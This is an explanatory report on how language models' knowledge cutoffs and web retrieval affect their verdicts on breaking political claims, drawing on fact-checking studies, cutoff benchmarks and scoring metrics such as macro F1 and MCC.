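# Knowledge cutoffs and web retrieval when language models judge breaking political claims

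## How a language model judges a political claim

In May 2023 PolitiFact, an American organisation whose reporters rate the truth of political statements, tested ChatGPT on 40 claims the reporters had already rated. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, built on a large language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. The claims covered a range of subjects and ratings, and PolitiFact's staff asked the free version of ChatGPT two questions about each. Abels (2023) reported in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* that ChatGPT gave the same rating as the journalists half of the time. Otherwise it made a mistake, declined to answer or came to a different conclusion.

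The free version of ChatGPT had training data that ended in September 2021, which caused some of its errors. It wrongly rated a claim about the RESTRICT Act because the bill was newer than its training data, and it confused a new bill of Florida Governor Ron DeSantis with an old one. Other errors were unrelated to the cutoff. ChatGPT could give different ratings when asked the same question twice, and it missed a ban on whole milk in New York schools that had been law for a decade. Abels did not count how many errors had each cause, and 40 claims would be a small sample for such a count.

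Since then the gap has shrunk from twenty months to a few, and chatbots have gained web search. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of a model released in September 2026. Chatbots still make errors, but estimates of how often differ widely. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voters' questions and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of the answers, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of election answers, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The two studies used different questions and models, and probably different definitions of an error. Neither measured the narrower task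 of judging a claim that somebody else has made.

### The task and its labels

A language model judging a political claim receives the claim, usually with the name of whoever made it and sometimes with a date. It returns a verdict, chosen from a fixed list of labels, and a justification of a few sentences. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a nearly minimal prompt: an instruction to act as a fact-checker, a list of labels with definitions, then one line for the speaker and one for the claim.

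Much of the research borrows its labels from PolitiFact, whose scale has six grades:

- True: the statement is accurate and omits nothing significant.
- Mostly true: it is accurate but needs clarification or more information.
- Half true: it is accurate in part, but omits important details or takes things out of context.
- Mostly false: it has an element of truth but ignores critical facts that would change the impression.
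- False: it is inaccurate.
- Pants on Fire: it is inaccurate and also ridiculous.

DeVerna and colleagues added "Not enough information" to these labels so that a model could abstain. Other experiments use only two labels, supported and refuted.

Researchers score the model on how well its verdicts agree with the reference verdicts, the labels that human fact-checkers gave. On the middle grades, two judges can agree on every fact and still choose different labels. For example, PolitiFact gave a rating of Mostly True to a claim that George Washington mandated smallpox vaccinations for his troops, because he did order inoculation by an older method. ChatGPT called the claim False because smallpox vaccines did not yet exist.

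PolitiFact also places the burden of proof on the speaker and rates a statement on the information known at the time, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*. A "False" rating can therefore mean that nobody found any evidence for the statement. PolitiFact rated two invented quotations False for that reason, one attributed to Kamala Harris and one to Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. ChatGPT also reported no record of either, but it rated the Harris quotation "categorically" false and refused to rate the Greene quotation. Unlike a reporter who has searched for evidence, a model that answers without looking anything up may find none only because its training text ends too early.

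The date matters because the right verdict on a claim can change over time. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook treated it as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it, then allowed them again in May 2021, when the hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention. Some newer systems therefore make the date part of the input. *OpenFC* (2026) is a system that searches the web and opens pages before it answers. Its prompt includes a timestamp after which no evidence counts, and its software filters out pages that are dated later or whose date it can't establish.

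### Parametric knowledge and retrieval

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. The model retains information from that text only insofar as the parameters make some continuations likelier than others. What it can recall without looking anything up is called parametric knowledge. This knowledge comes without sources or dates, and it stays fixed once training ends. Given a claim about a later event, the model still produces a likely continuation, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to withhold an answer. Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "doesn't know when it doesn't know something". A model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues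 (2026) had models repeatedly judge claims that had already been checked, without giving them any evidence to read. GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong verdict every time on about a third of the claims.

In retrieval augmentation, software turns the claim into a query, fetches documents and puts passages from them into the prompt. The model then predicts its verdict from the claim and the passages together. Its parameters do not change, so it does not retain the passages for later users' questions. The documents can be whatever a search engine returns, as in open web search, or come from a collection that somebody chose in advance, as in curated retrieval. DeVerna and colleagues built such a collection from 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the three, six or nine closest in meaning to each claim. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the article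 about the claim itself was among the closest three in 96% of cases. An archive like this can work very well for claims that fact-checkers have already rated, but it has no entry for breaking claims they have not yet rated.

### Three states of a claim

A political claim may have been settled before a model's training data ended, settled afterwards, or not settled yet. In the second case, the answer is on the web but not in the model. The same claim can fall into different categories for different models, and its category can change over time.

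Claims of voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election were already old by September 2021, and ChatGPT thoroughly debunked several of them without web access in PolitiFact's test. Search can add citations to such answers and supply facts the model didn't reliably learn in training, such as the whole-milk law, but the model has a fair chance of judging old claims correctly without search.

One example is the claim that the Democrats won the House of Representatives in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The vote took place six months after the end of GPT-6 Astra's training data, so on its own the model can at best offer a forecast. The answer was clear on the web as soon as the Associated Press called the result, which Scripps News reported in *Democrats will win control of US House, retaking control from Republicans* (2026). One search provides the missing information, as long as the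 system runs it and the model follows the results.

An older case shows the repair at work. In July 2024 Donald Trump opened his speech to the Republican convention by thanking Americans for their support after the attempt on his life the Saturday before. GZERO Media ran the passage through several tools. ChatGPT at first cautioned that it could not rate a claim so recent, then offered to search, and after the search it found the statement accurate. Originality, a fact-checking tool whose training data stopped before 2024, rated the statement false on the ground that there had been no assassination attempt in 2023. (A chatbot's denial in January 2026 that American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, was an error of the same family.)

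Suppose someone had claimed early on 4 November 2026 that Mary Peltola had won the Senate race in Alaska. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) showed her opponent, Dan S. Sullivan, slightly ahead and the race undecided. Even a perfect search engine could not have found anything more conclusive. A judge that answered "false" because Peltola was behind would have been guessing, as would one that answered "true". The evidence supported only "not enough information". On the following Saturday, the Senate races in Alaska and Mississippi and 19 House contests were still undecided, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democrats expand House control as more midterm races called*. Search could establish that the Alaska race was undecided, but more votes had to be counted before the claim could be judged true or false.

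Unsettled claims about elections are easy to judge, because news outlets report that a race is undecided and a search will find those reports. Fabrications come with no such reports. In the autumn of 2026 a video clip, probably altered with AI, purported to show a former student accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. The allegation was unfounded, but Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it when NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked about it. AFP's fact-checkers debunked the clip in late October. When AFP tested the tools after the debunking had spread, they cited professional fact-checkers. The claim was by then settled, and the answers most likely improved because the web had changed. Microsoft said in its defence that there had been "limited reliable information available" when NewsGuard asked its question.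 That explains why Copilot could not refute the story, but not why it repeated the story instead of withholding a verdict.

A post-cutoff claim concerns an event that happened after the model's knowledge ends, whether or not the matter has since been settled. Sun and colleagues likewise count a claim as new for a model if the event came after its training cutoff. A breaking claim is one that somebody judges while reporting is incomplete and before any fact-check of it exists. Every breaking claim is post-cutoff for a deployed model, because developers release a model months after its training data ends. This includes a new allegation about an old event, since the clip or document that needs checking is new. But a post-cutoff claim may no longer be breaking. By November 2026, most of what had happened since April was post-cutoff for GPT-6 Astra but had long stopped being breaking news.

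Experiments on claims that have already been fact-checked provide little evidence about how a language model judges breaking claims. DeVerna and colleagues tested claims from 2007 to October 2024, all of which PolitiFact had ruled on. They list the "breaking news problem" among their limitations and write that they did not test it.

### Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy, the share of all claims that the judge labels correctly, is the obvious score and a poor one here, because collections of fact-checked claims contain more falsehoods than truths. Researchers therefore also count label by label. Recall on true claims is the share of the true claims that the judge calls true, and recall on false claims is the share of the false ones that it calls false. Precision looks from the other side: of the claims that the judge called false, how many were? The F1 score of a label combines the two,

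F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the labels, so that a rare label weighs as much as a common one.

Suppose that 70 of 100 claims are false and 30 are true, and that the judge answers "false" every time without reading the claims. Its accuracy is 70%. For the label "false", precision is 70/100 = 0.70 and recall is 70/70 = 1, so F1 is 1.40/1.70, or about 0.82. For the label "true", recall is 0/30 and F1 is 0. Macro F1 is the average of 0.82 and 0, about 0.41, so the judge scores fairly well on accuracy but badly on macro F1.

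Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B on 2,554 claims, of which fact-checkers had refuted 1,735. They calculated that answering "refuted" every time would give an accuracy of 0.679 and a macro F1 of 0.405. With no evidence to read, the model reached an accuracy of 0.710, three points higher, and a macro F1 of 0.640. It recognised 85% of the false claims but only 42% of the true ones, a weakness that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

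Scores on six grades cannot be compared directly with scores on two, because adding grades lowers the score a judge can get by always giving the same answer. In the main comparison by DeVerna and colleagues, 1,931 of the 6,137 claims were graded "False", so a judge that answered "False" every time would have had an accuracy of 31% and a macro F1 of 0.08. GPT-4o, working from parametric knowledge alone, had a lower accuracy, 27%, but a much higher macro F1, 0.26. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the comparison, rarely answered "True" but was right whenever it did, so its precision for that grade was perfect while its recall on the 639 True claims rounded to zero. Answering "not enough information" on a claim that has a reference verdict also lowers a judge's recall without changing its precision.

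Low recall on true claims is itself harmful. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised experiment in which people read political headlines with a model's fact-checks. People believed true news less when the model had wrongly labelled it false. A model can easily make this mistake about recent events because its training ended before they happened. If it takes this lack of information as proof that a claim is false, it will reject true reports and be right about false ones only by accident. It would still appear fairly accurate on a test set in which 70% of the claims are false.

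## Where a model's knowledge of events ends

Developers publish a stated cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. OpenAI does so for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for the current Claude models. Older models remain available, and Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists dates for several of them. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* (2026), a third-party compilation, gives one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

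| Model | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | January, February or July 2025 |

The midterm elections came four months after the latest of these dates, so the whole autumn campaign and the results fall after the cutoff of every model in the table.

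Claude Haiku 4.5 has several dates partly because Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of cutoff. The training data cutoff is the date of the latest text used to train the model. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which Anthropic considers the model's knowledge most complete and dependable. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data run to July 2025 but that its knowledge is at its best only up to January. Anthropic doesn't always keep the two apart. Its help page says that Sonnet 4.6's training data end in August 2025, but the spring 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that month as the reliable cutoff and lists training data running five months longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as both dates for Fable 5.1, although the model came out on 1 September. Either Anthropic now covers the last months before a cutoff as well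 as the earlier ones, or it has become less cautious in choosing the reliable date.

### Why the boundary is blurred

A model's effective cutoff, the date after which its answers stop reflecting events, often comes before its stated cutoff. One reason is that people keep writing about an event for years. A new law first appears in a few news reports, followed by commentary, court rulings and encyclopedia articles, most of which repeat what the law does. If a model's training data end a month after the vote, they include only the first reports. Models tend to learn a fact better the more often it appears in their training data, so the model may recall the law poorly or not at all. The problem is worse for small events, such as a committee vote in a state legislature, which may never get the coverage that a presidential election gets within a day.

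Old copies of web pages have a similar effect. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies the web. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who located effective cutoffs by measuring the probability a model assigns to texts of different dates. They traced the mismatch between effective and stated cutoffs to outdated pages in Common Crawl and to duplicates that developers' software had missed. If a training set holds ten old copies of an article naming the former minister and only one copy naming the new minister, the model will probably name the former minister.

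Later training can teach a model about events after its stated cutoff. After pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers may continue with fresher text, and they then train the model on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, in which case the preference data can contain a little information about later events. So a model can lack much from before its stated cutoff and still know an isolated fact from after it.

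### Measuring the boundary from outside

Cheng and colleagues' method needs the model's internal probabilities, which most commercial developers don't disclose. Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz, designed a test that needs only the model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted about 8,400 questions, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. A typical question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. They discarded questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because their answers were predictable.

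This leaves about seven questions a week. Each model answers all of them and is told not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 compares each answer with the correct one and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement while allowing for chance, was 0.81 for one and 0.83 for the other.

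An algorithm called PELT then goes through the scores in order of date and looks for abrupt changes in their average. It cuts the series into segments in whatever way minimises

total cost = sum of the segments' costs + penalty × number of cuts.

The algorithm measures how far the scores in each segment are from their average, usually as a sum of squared differences, and adds a penalty for each cut. For example, ten scores might be five 2s followed by five 0s. Without a cut, the average is 1, every score differs from it by 1, and the sum is 10. A cut in the middle reduces the sum to 0 but adds one penalty, so the algorithm makes the cut if the penalty is below 10. A second cut would add another penalty without reducing the sum. The researchers don't have to choose the number of cuts in advance, which matters because a model's knowledge may fade in several steps.

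The table gives the results for seven models. The "own answer" is what the model replied when the researchers asked for its cutoff.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops in accuracy | Average score before the first drop (0–2) | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 1.46 | 99% |
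| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 1.41 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 0.36 | 13% |

Grok-4, from xAI, comes closest to having a single, sharp cutoff. Its answers were good for events up to November 2024, the cutoff xAI gives, and then got worse in two steps only weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4's average score began to fall much earlier, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. It therefore had only partial knowledge of the news for almost two years before its stated cutoff.

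Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4's pretraining may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a limited amount of newer text. Their results give a reason to doubt this. Eleven models from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine companies stopped pretraining in the same two weeks. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that all the models use, seems a more likely cause. The last drop differs from model to model and is better evidence of where each one's knowledge ends.

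GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, is the most worrying case for fact-checking. Its accuracy dropped ten months before its stated cutoff, yet after the drop it refused only 32% of the questions and scored 0.19 on average. An average that low means at most one answer in ten earned full marks, so at least 58% of the questions got an answer that was wrong or only partly right. Claude Sonnet 4 had just as little knowledge of events after its last drop in accuracy, but it refused 95% of the time, which does a user much less harm. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model in the table, refused least often.

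Some of the scores are wrong. A model can guess the winner of a tennis match half the time, and DeepSeek-V3 sometimes gives points for plausible mistakes, such as saying that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025 (he died in March of that year). These errors are too rare to hide a drop in scores. In one model that Pęzik and colleagues examined, 20 of 252 answers about events after the cutoff got full marks. The choice of news is a bigger limitation for political claims. Just over half of the questions came from two British news sites, the Independent and the Daily Mail, and on average ten outlets had covered each story. Bills in state legislatures get far less coverage, so a model's knowledge of them probably ends earlier than the benchmark suggests. The researchers plan versions for individual countries, starting with Poland. Their published results only cover models from August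 2025 or earlier, so they can't confirm the 2026 cutoff dates that OpenAI and Anthropic now give.

### Not answering and not knowing

A model may have learned to respond that it doesn't know about anything after a certain date. Paleka and colleagues asked the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o that appears in the table when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it responded that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added one line to its instructions giving its cutoff as November 2023 and asked again, it answered that the two had met on 15 November 2023 at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. This was correct, even though the meeting was announced only on 8 November, after OpenAI's stated cutoff of October.

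This is a single example, and Paleka and colleagues write that they cannot confirm that the model's training data covered the meeting. The press had discussed a visit by Xi in October, and the model may have guessed the most likely date. Even so, the example affects how to read the GPT-4o row in the table. The model refused 99% of the questions about events after October 2023, and a test that counts refusals as failures does not show whether the model lacked the information or withheld it. LLMLagBench finds the date at which the answers stop. That is the date that matters to somebody who wants a verdict, but researchers who test models on later events also need to allow for knowledge that the refusals hide, and Paleka and colleagues advise a margin of a few months.

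Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok-4 gave a date that was a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, which was two years too early. September 2021 was the cutoff of the first ChatGPT, and GPT-OSS-120B may be repeating a date that appears all over the web. Llama 3.3 gave Meta's official date, which is three months later than the point where the model's accuracy dropped.

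Models also seldom mention their cutoff unprompted. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge Chinese news claims and studied the explanations. On average the models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time, and only Yi-large did so consistently, in over 95% of cases. But the claims were older than each model's cutoff, which gave the models less reason to mention it, and the models' training data ended in August 2024 or earlier. The figure therefore doesn't establish how often a current model would warn a user about a claim from last week. Guo and colleagues also report that the models got facts wrong in 75% of a sample of time-sensitive items because they failed to recognise outdated knowledge. That figure needs some caution too, because one of their examples is the answer that Joe Biden is president, which they mark as outdated in 2024, when he still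 was.

### Recent facts in the standing instructions

A developer can tell a model about later events without retraining it by putting them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer's software places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes a version for chats without web search. The latest one in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), dated 9 November 2026, gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of January 2025. It also states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the November 2024 election and took office on 20 January 2025.

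Both events fall before the cutoff. Anthropic presumably added them to the instructions because the model did not reliably recall even a presidential election from the last three months before that date. Simon Willison, a programmer who annotated the instructions for an earlier generation of Claude, compares such texts to warning signs because readers can often treat them as a list of the model's past mistakes.

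The instructions also cover an event from long after the cutoff. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. According to the instructions, Claude "knows about them only from this notice" and should not deny that the suspension happened. Anthropic gives the same notice to Claude Opus 5. For all other events after January 2025, Haiku 4.5 should avoid agreeing with or denying claims and should tell the user to turn on web search for current news. Anthropic's *System prompts* changed its description of the model's knowledge of such events from "can't know" in the October 2025 version to "often can't know" in the 2026 version. The newer wording is more accurate, because the training data run to July 2025 and general knowledge is sometimes enough to refute a claim about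 an unseen event.

A patch of this kind contains only what the developer thought to include. When Anthropic revised the instructions on 9 November, six days after the midterm elections, it updated the names of its newest models but added nothing about the result. If a user without web search tells Haiku 4.5 that the Democrats have won the House, the instructions can at most keep the model from agreeing or disagreeing. The patch also leaves out what followed from the facts it states. A model that has read one sentence about Trump's inauguration still has no information about the orders he has signed since, or about most of the people he has appointed. The patch cannot help with breaking claims, because a developer cannot add a fact that nobody has established yet.

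Many fact-checking tools don't receive these system prompt updates. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the updates apply to Anthropic's own website and apps but not to the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. A fact-checking service that sends claims to Claude through the API gets neither the election result nor the rule about later events unless its operators supply their own.

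## Verdicts on events the model has never read about

A model's verdict on an event it has never read about can be as confident as one based on memory. Without memory of the event, the model relies on how plausible the claim sounds, whether it agrees with older facts, how it is worded, and how often similar claims were false in the training text.

### Four errors

The simplest error is to deny a real event, as ChatGPT did when it rejected the news of Maduro's capture. When the training text contains no evidence for a claim, the model answers as if no evidence exists.

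A model can also reject a true claim because its training data contains an older fact. On 31 July 2025 Myanmar's military government ended a four-year state of emergency and announced an election for December. Sun and colleagues list this among the events that were new to six models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data of such models includes years of reports that the emergency was in force, which could lead them to reject the news that it had ended. The same error can occur with claims about who holds an office, who is running or who won last time, as when Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. Users may find this error harder to spot than a bare denial, because the model can support its verdict with a fact that used to be correct.

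Ignorance can also lead a model to accept a plausible falsehood. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, give the example of a claim that the Indonesian shop chain Alfamart had donated 6,000 coupons to help fight COVID-19. Fact-checkers rated it false. GPT-3.5, Mixtral and two Llama models rated it true, and GPT-4o gave no verdict. The claim was probably older than the models' cutoffs, but the models are unlikely to have read much about it, and many companies donated during the pandemic, which made the claim plausible.

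The fourth error is a correct verdict without a good reason. The 240 claims in the main test of *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) came from a larger pool of AI-written false claims about eight events that a language model did not know, such as the 2024 collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. General knowledge gave the model some basis for judging 122 of the 240, but it had none for 108. A judge that answered "false" every time would get all 108 right. In the larger pool, the model had no basis for judging over half of the claims about the bridge and over half of those about the Paris Olympics. The figure was only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, because conspiracy theories about the Forum are older than the model's training data.

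A model can also reach a correct verdict by luck because of how a claim is worded. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, observed that Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, labelled emotionally charged statements as rumours without supporting evidence. This works fairly well on a collection of false rumours, but it would mislabel an accurate report written in emotional language.

Some correct verdicts on unseen events have a good basis. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a claim from November 2025 that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run. Trump was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so a model can tell that the claim is very unlikely without reading any news from that month. A test that scores only the verdict can't distinguish this kind of reasoning from a lucky guess.

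### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan simulated events unknown to a model by hiding the names in claims it might otherwise remember. They used AVeriTeC, a public collection of claims with fact-checkers' verdicts, many of them about events of 2020. Software replaced people, places, organisations and dates with numbered placeholders. It found nothing to replace in 241 of the 2,795 claims, leaving 2,554, of which 819 were true. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had already judged these 2,554 claims without evidence, with an accuracy of 0.710. It then judged them again with the names hidden.

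| | Original claims | Names hidden | Always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Macro F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |
| Recall on true claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall on false claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

Accuracy alone understates the effect of the names. Recall on true claims fell by 29 points, but accuracy fell by only three because the model also called more of the false claims false. It recognised about 238 fewer true claims and about 158 more false ones, a net loss of 80 correct verdicts out of 2,554.

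Masking the names completely reversed some verdicts. The model gave a probability of 1.00 to the true claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19, but 0.00 when the names were masked. The same happened with the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020. In the vaccine example, the masking software mislabeled COVID-19 as a person, so the masked claim described a vaccine against a person, and it was reasonable to reject it.

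The result was similar for phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size with different training. Its recall on true claims fell from 0.277 to 0.039, while its recall on false claims rose.

Hiding the names makes any claim harder to judge, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models had relied on memory. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It could not have memorised whether those claims turned out to be true, so any drop would come only from the lost information. Its recall on true claims instead rose from 0.394 to 0.686.

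The control leaves another possibility open. Each model may have a habitual answer, "false" for Qwen3-14B and "true" for GPT-2-XL, and return to it when a claim becomes vague. Lu and Setiawan reasoned that a habit would shift the verdicts on true and false claims equally, while lost memories would mainly affect the true ones. They compared the average change in the probability of "true":

| Model | Change on true claims | Change on false claims |
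|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.279 | −0.089 |
| phi-4 | −0.250 | −0.075 |
| GPT-2-XL | +0.087 | +0.096 |

They conclude that most of the drop in Qwen3-14B's recall comes from memorised outcomes that the model could no longer access. This is probably too strong. The model already gave "true" a low probability for most false claims, so that probability had little room to fall. After masking, the share of false claims it called true fell from 15% to 6%, a relative fall of 59%. The relative fall for true claims was not much larger, at 69%, so a general shift towards "false" could explain a good part of the change. GPT-2-XL is also a weak control because its accuracy was only 0.606 even with the names visible, lower than always answering "false" would achieve.

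The experiment gives clearer evidence that the two newer models usually answer "false" when they have little to recall. With the names hidden, Qwen3-14B rejected 87% of the true claims and phi-4 rejected 96%.

Even so, a masked claim only imitates a claim about an unknown event, because a real claim about last week's news usually contains names the model knows. What the model knows about those names can mislead it, as older reports about Myanmar might, or help it, as Barron Trump's age does. Hiding the names removes both effects, so the experiment can't show how often outdated facts cause wrong verdicts. Lu and Setiawan leave claims from after the training cutoff to future work and expect that an ordinary model "should fall hard" on them.

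### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

Two studies from 2025 compared verdicts on claims from before and after the cutoff and found opposite results. Saju and colleagues gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages, published between 2007 and 2024. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict" and had no web search. The researchers reduced the fact-checkers' ratings to two labels, counting partly false and misleading claims as false, and split the claims at each model's stated cutoff. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72.6% on the earlier claims to 80.5% on the later ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose more, from 66.1% to 79.8%. The smaller Llama 3.1 model's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.6%, while the larger one's stayed at around 55%.

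These figures must exclude the claims that models declined to judge. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of all claims, so its overall accuracy could not have been 73% if refusals had counted as errors. It judged about 42% of all the claims correctly.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,000 claims from fact-checking websites and existing datasets. They told seven models to answer "true" or "false" if the evidence was strong and "unknown" only if there was no evidence either way. For the cutoff comparison, they used the same two groups of claims for every model, one from before 2024 and one from 2025.

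The main measures were macro F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1. An MCC of 0 means that the judge is as likely to call a false claim true as it is to call a true claim true.

| Model | Macro F1, before 2024 | Macro F1, 2025 | MCC, before 2024 | MCC, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.729 | 0.644 | 0.471 | 0.291 | 5.6% | 9.0% |
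| GPT-4o | 0.701 | 0.487 | 0.405 | −0.022 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.698 | 0.542 | 0.396 | 0.085 | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 0.686 | 0.516 | 0.377 | 0.183 | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.679 | 0.454 | 0.360 | −0.066 | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.664 | 0.485 | 0.332 | 0.003 | 10.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.648 | 0.519 | 0.296 | 0.040 | 11.1% | 20.5% |

On the 2025 claims, GPT-4o, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen did about as well as chance at telling true from false. All seven models answered "unknown" more often, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 71% of the claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, declined least.

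Every model's share of "unknown" answers in the later group is an exact multiple of 0.25%, which suggests that the group had only 400 claims. With so few claims, GPT-4o's MCC of 0.085 is hard to distinguish from zero, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain its fall from 0.405.

### Can the mix of claims explain the disagreement?

The studies used different scores, which respond differently to the share of false claims. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.2 on true claims and 0.9 on false ones. If 50 of 100 claims are false, it gets 10 true and 45 false claims right, an accuracy of 55%. If 90 are false, it gets 2 true and 81 false claims right, so its accuracy rises to 83% even though the judge is no better. The table adds a second judge, with a recall of 0.7 on both kinds of claim.

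| Recall on true / false claims | Share of false claims | Accuracy | Macro F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.9 | 50% | 55% | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 / 0.9 | 90% | 83% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 50% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 90% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

A growing share of false claims can therefore raise one judge's accuracy by 28 points and lower another's macro F1 by 14 points, even though neither judge has changed. In principle, this could produce both the rise that Saju and colleagues found and much of the fall in RealFactBench. It could not easily produce GPT-4o's MCC of about zero, because the second judge's MCC would still be about 0.09 even if 99 in 100 claims were false.

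It is harder to establish whether the mix did change, because Saju and colleagues don't report the shares of true and false claims before and after the cutoffs. Anyone could calculate the shares from their published dataset, *FactSpan* (2025), which lists a date and a label for each claim. There is good reason to expect a change, because the claims up to 2020 come from an older research dataset and the later ones come from a feed of ClaimReview, a format fact-checkers use to publish their verdicts for search engines. For GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, every claim after the cutoff comes from the newer source.

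Other collections suggest that recent claims are mostly false. *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 54% of PolitiFact's ratings from after ChatGPT's cutoff were False and another 18% Pants on Fire, a significantly different distribution from that of the earlier ratings. He et al. also used ClaimReview. In one selection of 154 claims from late 2025, fact-checkers had refuted 105, supported 19, and found too little evidence to decide the other 30. A judge that always answered "false" would have been right on 85% of the claims with a definite verdict, more than GPT-4o's 80.5%. The two samples differ in period and language, so this comparison shows only that high accuracy on such claims may require no knowledge of the events.

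Saju and colleagues ran a regression on GPT-3.5's verdicts that controlled for the fact-checkers' label, and found that the odds of a correct verdict rose by about 10% with each later year of publication. This suggests that a growing share of false claims isn't the whole explanation for the trend.

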